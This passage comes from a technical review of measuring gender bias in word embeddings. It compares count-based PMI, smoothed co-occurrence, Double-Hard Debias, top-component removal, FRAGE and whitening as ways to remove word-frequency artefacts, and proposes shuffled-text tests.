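Here $D$ is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average is therefore male whenever the corpus as a whole resembles the text about men more than the text about women. Wikipedia probably does, if only because it contains more text about men, which makes the words typical of that text more common. This conjecture applies only to the original text, because in a shuffled corpus all three word distributions are the same apart from chance.

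### Associations that counts miss

The main objection to PMI is that it captures only direct association, where the target word and a gender term occur near each other. Word vectors also capture indirect association, where words such as "boat" and "ship" are related through shared neighbours.

Indirect association helps when data are scarce. Valentini and colleagues give the example of "nurture" and "nourish", which have similar meanings, though "nourish" is rarer in Wikipedia. The PMI score of "nurture" was significantly different from zero, while that of "nourish" was not. From "nourish" alone, a researcher could not have told whether the text was neutral or the data insufficient. Valentini and colleagues recommend counting synonyms and other forms of a word together, but this requires the researcher to identify them all.

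Measuring bias this way can require a lot of text. If a corpus has three times as much text near male terms as near female terms, it takes about 36 female and 72 male co-occurrences to establish that a word is 1.5 times as likely to appear near female terms. Many words in the Wikipedia vocabulary are too rare to have that many, and studies that divide their text by city or decade have even less to work with. However, a wide PMI interval makes the shortage of data visible, whereas a rare word's vector yields a number that looks precise.

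Valentini and colleagues reply that indirect associations are hard to trace back to the text. In the film subtitles, "evil" has a male bias when measured by PMI but a female bias when measured by a vector-based score. Anyone can find the sentences in which "evil" occurs near "he" or "she". The vector score could reflect these co-occurrences, shared neighbours, neighbours of neighbours, or the frequency of the gender terms, and we can't separate their effects using the score alone.

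The two results for "evil" can both be valid because they measure different kinds of association. Researchers studying how writers describe men and women need to measure direct association. To study whether an occupation belongs to a broadly feminine topic, they may need to measure indirect association, since a text can link nursing with women through "midwife" and "maternity" without using "she" in the same sentence as "nurse".

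### Smoothed counts from trained vectors

A compromise is to train vectors but use them only to estimate direct co-occurrence. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence*, did this with the context vectors that SGNS produces alongside its word vectors. They estimate the association between a target $w$ and a gender term $c$ as

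$$e_{w:c}=\sigma(v_w\cdot v'_c)$$

This is the probability that SGNS assigns to the pair being real neighbours rather than a word and random noise. The score is the average probability over the female terms minus the average over the male terms. Training generalises from similar words, so a pair that never co-occurs still gets a sensible estimate. For example, the estimate for "nourish" could draw on the contexts of "nurture". For GloVe, Rekabsaz and colleagues use the dot product of the two vectors without $\sigma$.

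They trained vectors on the 2017 Wikipedia and compared the scores with women's share of US occupations, using 28 terms for each gender. The "positive PMI" in this table comes directly from counts, with negative values set to zero:

| Method | Correlation, 40 occupations | Correlation, 96 occupations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive PMI | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| SGNS, cosine | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| SGNS, smoothed co-occurrence | 0.61 | 0.70 |
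| GloVe, cosine | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| GloVe, smoothed co-occurrence | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Smoothed co-occurrence did better than cosine for SGNS in both sets, but made little difference for GloVe. The gains are modest and based on few occupations. Simple counts did about as well as SGNS cosines, which agrees with the results of Valentini and colleagues.

Rekabsaz and colleagues also showed how to partly trace indirect association. They rebuilt each word's vector as a list of its estimated co-occurrences with every word in the vocabulary, then looked for the shared neighbours that contributed most to the cosine score. For "nurse" these included "midwife", "matron" and "Filipina", and for "captain" they included "commanded", "enlisted" and "Hugh". They consider many such words irrelevant to how far people perceive a job as female or male. Whether the words are irrelevant depends on the research question,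 as they acknowledge with the example of pink, which might be linked to girls through clothes. "Commanded" may well be good evidence that a text portrays military leadership as male.

In a further experiment, they added a copy of every sentence with its gender terms swapped. Scores for gender-neutral occupations moved towards zero with both methods, and slightly more with smoothed co-occurrence. They take this as a sign that smoothed co-occurrence is more sensitive to social change. But swapping also makes "she" as common as "he", and "hers" as common as "his", since their list pairs those two words. The experiment therefore changes the gender terms' frequencies as well as their contexts, and the change in frequencies alone could explain some of the shift in the cosine scores.

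Smoothed co-occurrence avoids dividing by the lengths of the gender terms' vectors, a step that caused the error in the 2019 proof. It is still affected by the gap of about 0.3 between a neutral word's inner products with "she" and "he" at word2vec's usual settings. With five noise words, and with "she" and "he" as the only gender terms, this gap would give the neutral word a score of roughly +0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Rekabsaz and colleagues did not test their method on shuffled text, which would show whether the real shift is that small and whether it varies with the target word's frequency.

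## Removing frequency from the vectors

A researcher can try to correct the vectors before computing any scores, rather than replace cosines with counts. Several corrections exist, and most can be applied to pretrained vectors. They improve results on various language tasks, but nobody seems to have shown that they remove the effect of word frequency on gender scores.

### Doubling the sentences with "boy"

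In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) wanted to remove gender bias from vectors used in software and suspected that word frequency was interfering with this. Removal methods usually start by calculating a gender direction from difference vectors such as "boy" minus "girl". If frequency changes these difference vectors, the method removes the wrong direction.

To test how word frequency affects the difference vectors between gendered words, researchers trained GloVe on a corpus of a billion words, then retrained it after doubling the sentences that contain "boy". The length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Its angles to the difference vectors of other gender pairs also shifted noticeably. Changing the frequency of "daughter" had a similar effect.

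GloVe starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text would differ slightly. The other pairs serve as a rough control for this variation. The change for "boy" and "girl" was about three times that for "man" and "woman", which suggests that it was not only due to chance. Wang and colleagues don't report a second run on the unchanged corpus, which would have measured the random variation directly.

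Doubling the sentences doubles every co-occurrence count for "boy", which adds log 2 to every logarithm. GloVe's adjustable constant for "boy" could absorb that increase, so the logarithms give no obvious reason for the vector to change. However, doubling also changes the weighting function in a way the constant can't absorb, because pairs that co-occurred fewer than 50 times now have about 1.7 times as much weight in training. The vector may therefore have moved partly because its rarer neighbours gained influence. That is still an effect of frequency, but it is different from the vector encoding how common "boy" is.

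### How Double-Hard Debias works

The method extends Hard Debias, which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016. Hard Debias takes ten pairs of gender terms, subtracts each pair's midpoint from its two vectors, and finds the first principal component of the results. This is the gender direction $b$, scaled to length one. For every word that ought to be neutral, the program then computes

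$$w' = w - (w \cdot b)\,b$$

so that "nurse", for example, ends up at right angles to the gender direction.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that much of the gender information survives this step. Words that used to lean female are still neighbours, and a simple clustering program can separate them from the words that used to lean male. Wang and colleagues use this test to decide what else to remove. They take the 500 most female and 500 most male words in the original vectors and use the program to sort them into two clusters. An accuracy of 100% means the clusters match the two genders perfectly, and 50% means they are unrelated to gender.

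The full procedure has five steps:

1. Subtract the average of all the word vectors from each vector.
2. Find the principal components of the centred vectors.
3. For each candidate component, remove it from the thousand gendered words, apply Hard Debias to them and measure the clustering accuracy.
4. Choose the component that gave the lowest accuracy and remove it from every word.
5. Apply Hard Debias to the result.

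For GloVe vectors from Wikipedia, the procedure chose the second component. For word2vec vectors from Google News, it chose the eighth.

### What the extra step adds

The main test was WinoBias, a set of sentences for programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. One example is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A second version has "she" instead of "he". A program that relies on stereotypes does better on the first version, so the gap between its scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences measures its bias. WinoBias has two sentence patterns, and these are the gaps in percentage points:

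| Word vectors | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original GloVe | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| Hard Debias | 19.7 | 2.3 |
| Hard Debias on all words | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 7.7 | 0.9 |

(The published scores behind the first figure, 77.7 and 48.2, actually differ by 29.5.)

Double-Hard Debias has the smallest gaps, and the program's score on an ordinary test of the same skill fell only from 66.5 to 66.4. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from removing the extra component. Standard Hard Debias doesn't change words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", while the version in the third row changes every word. The published algorithm for Double-Hard Debias also covers the whole vocabulary. If it does change every word, the third row is the fair comparison, and removing the extra component reduces each gap by 2.7 points. Wang and colleagues don't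 report repeated training runs, so some of that reduction could be due to chance.

Clustering accuracy fell from 62.1% with Hard Debias to 55.5% for the thousand GloVe words, and from 74.3% to 52.3% in word2vec. But the removed component was chosen to lower this accuracy, so WinoBias is the more independent test.

In GloVe, the extra step hardly changed the WEAT results. For career against family, the effect size was 1.81 in the original vectors, 1.55 after Hard Debias and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias. For science against the arts, the corresponding figures were 0.88, 0.16 and 0.15. These results don't show how removing the component would affect an ordinary gender score, because Hard Debias had already removed the gender direction. To find out, Wang and colleagues would have had to run the WEAT on vectors that lacked the component but kept the gender direction.

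### Was the component really frequency?

The algorithm selects the component whose removal best mixes up male and female words, without using word counts. That component could relate to sport or fashion rather than frequency. The gain on WinoBias is therefore evidence that removing the component helps, but not that the component represents frequency.

The second GloVe component plausibly encodes frequency, since earlier work had found that the top two components of word vectors follow it. This is much less obvious for the eighth component of word2vec. It is also not entirely clear which words were used to compute the components. The algorithm uses the whole vocabulary, but the accompanying description could be read as using only the thousand gendered words, and a leading component of those words might well encode gender.

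Two checks would help show whether the correction removes frequency, but Wang and colleagues report neither. The first is to correlate each component with the logarithm of word frequency and see whether the components that matter most for clustering also follow frequency most closely. The second is to repeat the "boy" experiment on the corrected vectors. If the correction removes frequency, doubling the sentences should no longer move the difference vector much.

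Double-Hard Debias is meant for engineers. A social scientist could not use it to measure bias in a text, because its last step removes that bias from the vectors. Stopping after step 4 could still skew the measurement towards finding no bias, because that step picks the component whose removal makes male and female words hardest to tell apart. To measure bias, a researcher would have to choose the component by its relation to word counts instead.

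### Removing the top components

Wang and colleagues removed components from word vectors, an idea they took from Mu and Viswanath's *All-but-the-Top* (2017). Mu and Viswanath noticed that word vectors have a lot in common. In GloVe vectors from Common Crawl, the average of all the vectors had a length of 3.15, while the average length of a single vector was 8.30. In skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia, the figures were 1.25 and 2.32. After they subtracted the average vector, much of the variation lay in about 8 of the 300 dimensions.

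Their correction subtracts the average $\mu$ and then the first $D$ principal components $u_1, \ldots, u_D$:

$$v'(w) = (v(w) - \mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(u_i \cdot (v(w) - \mu)\big)\,u_i$$

They suggest setting $D$ to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, and use 2 for GloVe and 3 for word2vec. The method removes the strongest components, whereas data cleaning usually keeps those and drops the weakest.

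The correction made cosines correlate better with people's ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons, across seven datasets and two sets of vectors. The largest gain was for GloVe vectors on a dataset of rare words, where the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.52. That fits the idea that frequency had separated rare words from common words with similar meanings. In word2vec, however, the gain on the same dataset was less than 0.01. None of these tests involved gender scores.

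*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) gives the usual justification for the method, that word frequency is "arguably unrelated" to meaning. This is doubtful for social research. Common words tend to be more pleasant than rare ones, for example, and words for men's activities will be common in a text about men. A component that follows frequency in real text can also contain some of the meaning that a gender score should measure, and removing the component removes that meaning too.

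Suppose, as an invented example, that one direction in the vectors encodes frequency, with a value of 1 for rare words and 3 for words that occur more than 10,000 times. Only about 5% of the vocabulary in the Wikipedia corpus is that common, so the average is 1.1. Centring subtracts this average, which leaves common words at +1.9 and rare ones at −0.1. Common words still point the same way, so centring alone does little to reduce the effect of frequency on them. Removing the direction as a component sets both values to zero, which eliminates the effect in this example.

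In shuffled text, Valentini and colleagues found that frequency followed a path through the top two components, so removing only one would leave part of it behind. In real text, frequency could be spread across more components and mixed with topics. Researchers would then have to judge how many components to remove, and someone who tries several values of $D$ could end up choosing the one that gives the expected gender scores.

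### Training vectors that hide frequency

Gong and colleagues tried to keep frequency out of the vectors during training. Their method, FRAGE, adds a second program, the discriminator, which looks at a word's vector and guesses whether the word is popular or rare. The main program learns its usual task and also tries to make the discriminator fail. With $L_T$ for the error on the main task and $L_D$ for the discriminator's objective, training solves

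$$\min_{\text{vectors, model}}\;\max_{\text{discriminator}}\; L_T - \lambda L_D$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much hiding frequency matters relative to the task. Gong and colleagues used 0.1. If training succeeds, popular and rare words end up mixed together in the same region.

"FRAGE: Frequency-Agnostic Word Representation" argues that rare and popular words should not be separated in the vector space. More than half of the rare words examined were nouns, such as names of companies and cities, and over 30% were other grammatical forms of popular words. With skip-gram vectors, the FRAGE method raised the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.53 to 0.58 for rare words, and by about 0.03 on two other datasets. It also improved translation, text classification and next-word prediction.

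The method's weakness for gender scores is that it counts the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary as "popular". In the 2021 Wikipedia, that would include every word with more than about 1,300 occurrences, and therefore all sixteen of the usual gender terms, even "hers". The discriminator would not be trained to distinguish "hers" from "his" or "she" from "he", so training would do nothing directly to remove the differences in frequency between them. A discriminator that estimated the logarithm of each word's count would suit the problem better.

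FRAGE also requires access to the corpus, because it changes the training itself. It can't correct downloaded vectors.

### Whitening before the WEAT

Removing components requires a decision about how many to remove. Ono and colleagues avoid this with whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. If $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together, the new vector is

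$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

In effect, the program finds the principal components and divides each by its standard deviation, which shrinks the strong components relative to the weak ones. It uses ZCA whitening, which then rotates the result to bring it as close as possible to the original vectors. The rotation doesn't affect the WEAT because it leaves all cosines unchanged.

Ono and colleagues ran ten WEATs on seven models before and after whitening, which gives 70 combinations. Twelve results lost statistical significance and ten gained it, so 31% changed status. Five of the models were contextual ones such as BERT. The two static models were 100-dimensional GloVe vectors and word2vec vectors from Google News. These are their effect sizes on the three gender tests, where positive values mean that careers, mathematics or science lean male:

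| Test | GloVe, original | GloVe, whitened | word2vec, original | word2vec, whitened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Career against family | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics against arts | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 0.09 (ns) |
| Science against arts | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.59 (ns) |

The GloVe results remained significant, but two of the three word2vec results did not. This is odd if uneven spread was the problem, because the word2vec vectors were more evenly spread to begin with. Random pairs had an average cosine of 0.06 in word2vec and 0.19 in GloVe. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed results doesn't simply track how unevenly a model's vectors were spread.

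It is also unclear whether the whitened word2vec results are more accurate than the unwhitened ones. In GloVe, whitening made cosines correlate better with human similarity ratings on both word datasets, from 0.48 to 0.59 on one and from 0.30 to 0.38 on the other. In word2vec, one correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.66 and the other rose from 0.44 to 0.47. Whitening shrinks any direction with a lot of variation, whether it reflects frequency, topic or gender. The association between mathematics and men in word2vec may have been an artefact, or whitening may have shrunk the directions that contained it.

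The study does not test the role of word frequency. It does not report how common the words in the WEATs are or check whether whitening changes cosines differently for common and rare words. Frequency could explain some of the changes. In the largest test of White and Black names, for instance, the effect fell from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe and from 0.67 to 0.22 in word2vec. Van Loon and colleagues' account of rare names would predict such a drop if whitening removed frequency, but so would other explanations. An easy first step would be to compare the change in each name's score with the name's frequency.

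There is some evidence that whitening reduces frequency effects in static vectors. In *白色化が単語埋め込みに及ぼす効果の検証* ("Examining the effects of whitening on word embeddings"), Sasaki, Heinzerling and colleagues investigated why whitening improves performance. Their experiments suggested that it removes a word-frequency bias from static embeddings and has some other effect on contextual ones. They also published a journal article on the same question, *Examining the effect of whitening on static and contextualized word embeddings* (2023). Better performance on language tasks doesn't show how much of the gender error remains, because that error can be as small as 0.01 in cosine similarity.

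### Weighting each word by its frequency

Ordinary whitening counts every word in the vocabulary once, so the many rare words largely determine the average and the covariance. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, argue that each word should count as often as it occurs in text. If $p(w)$ is a word's share of the corpus, the average becomes

$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_w p(w)\,w$$

and the covariance uses the same weights. The rest of the procedure stays the same. The name comes from Zipf's law, which describes how unevenly words are distributed in language.

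They tested this on sentence similarity, comparing the cosines between sentence vectors with human ratings. The scores are out of 100:

| Correction | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Mu and Viswanath's method | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| Ordinary whitening | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Frequency-weighted whitening | 66.9 | 66.5 |

These gains are large, but much of the reason for them may not apply to gender scores. Yokoi and colleagues found that weighted whitening gives rarer, more informative words longer vectors. A word like "isotropy" then has more influence than "the" when a program adds up the vectors in a sentence, which is useful for comparing sentences. A gender score compares single words by cosine, which ignores vector length.

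Weighted whitening puts more information about frequency into the lengths of the vectors. This doesn't affect cosines, which ignore length, but it could increase the distortion in RIPA, which depends on the length of the target word's vector.

The invented example with one frequency direction shows how the weighting could still matter for cosines. Words with more than 10,000 occurrences make up about 5% of the Wikipedia vocabulary but roughly 90% of the running text. The weighted average is therefore 2.8 instead of 1.1, which leaves common words at +0.2 and rare ones at −1.8. Whitening then divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.44 without weights and 0.60 with them. If the vectors have 300 dimensions and the other 299 are unrelated to frequency, the frequency direction adds these amounts to the cosine of two words:

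| Whitening | Two common words | One common, one rare | Two rare words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| Frequency-weighted | 0.000 | −0.003 | 0.029 |

Neither version of whitening removes the frequency effect completely. Ordinary whitening leaves it among common words, whose vectors lie far from an average dominated by rare words, and weighted whitening leaves it among rare words.

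The sixteen usual gender terms are all common in this sense except "hers". After ordinary whitening, a common target word would be closer to the other fifteen terms than to "hers", so it would score −0.008, or slightly male. After weighted whitening, a common target word would score almost zero and a rare one about +0.004. Errors of this size would matter in a study like Bailey and colleagues', where the differences in cosine were all below 0.02.

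Weighted whitening thus looks more promising than ordinary whitening for studies of common words, at least in this simple case. But it requires word counts, which downloaded vectors usually lack, so researchers would have to take the counts from another corpus or estimate them from the order of the vocabulary.

### Testing the corrections on shuffled text

The shuffled-text test exposed the problem, but Valentini and colleagues applied it only to uncorrected vectors and the count-based score. There seem to be no published results on shuffled text for top-component removal, FRAGE, Double-Hard Debias, either form of whitening, balanced word lists or balanced corpora.

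The test would take little computation for every method except FRAGE, which has to train new vectors. Component removal and whitening are quick compared with training, so a researcher who has vectors from the shuffled copies could correct them and average the gender scores in each frequency bin. A successful correction would bring the average close to zero in every bin. Reporting the averages in units of cosine as well as effect sizes would be best, because whitening also changes the spread of the scores.

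Replacing every vector with random numbers would also pass this test, because the average scores would be zero. The corrected vectors therefore have to do well on real text too, for example by matching the Glasgow ratings of how feminine words are at least as closely as the original vectors do.

A correction that works on shuffled text may still fail on real text. In the original Wikipedia, the top components also reflect topics and grammar, so the same correction might remove less of the frequency effect and more meaning. The experiment that made "he" rarer can test whether a correction works on real text. If it does, "war" should get nearly the same gender score whether "he" occurs 11.8 million times or one million times.
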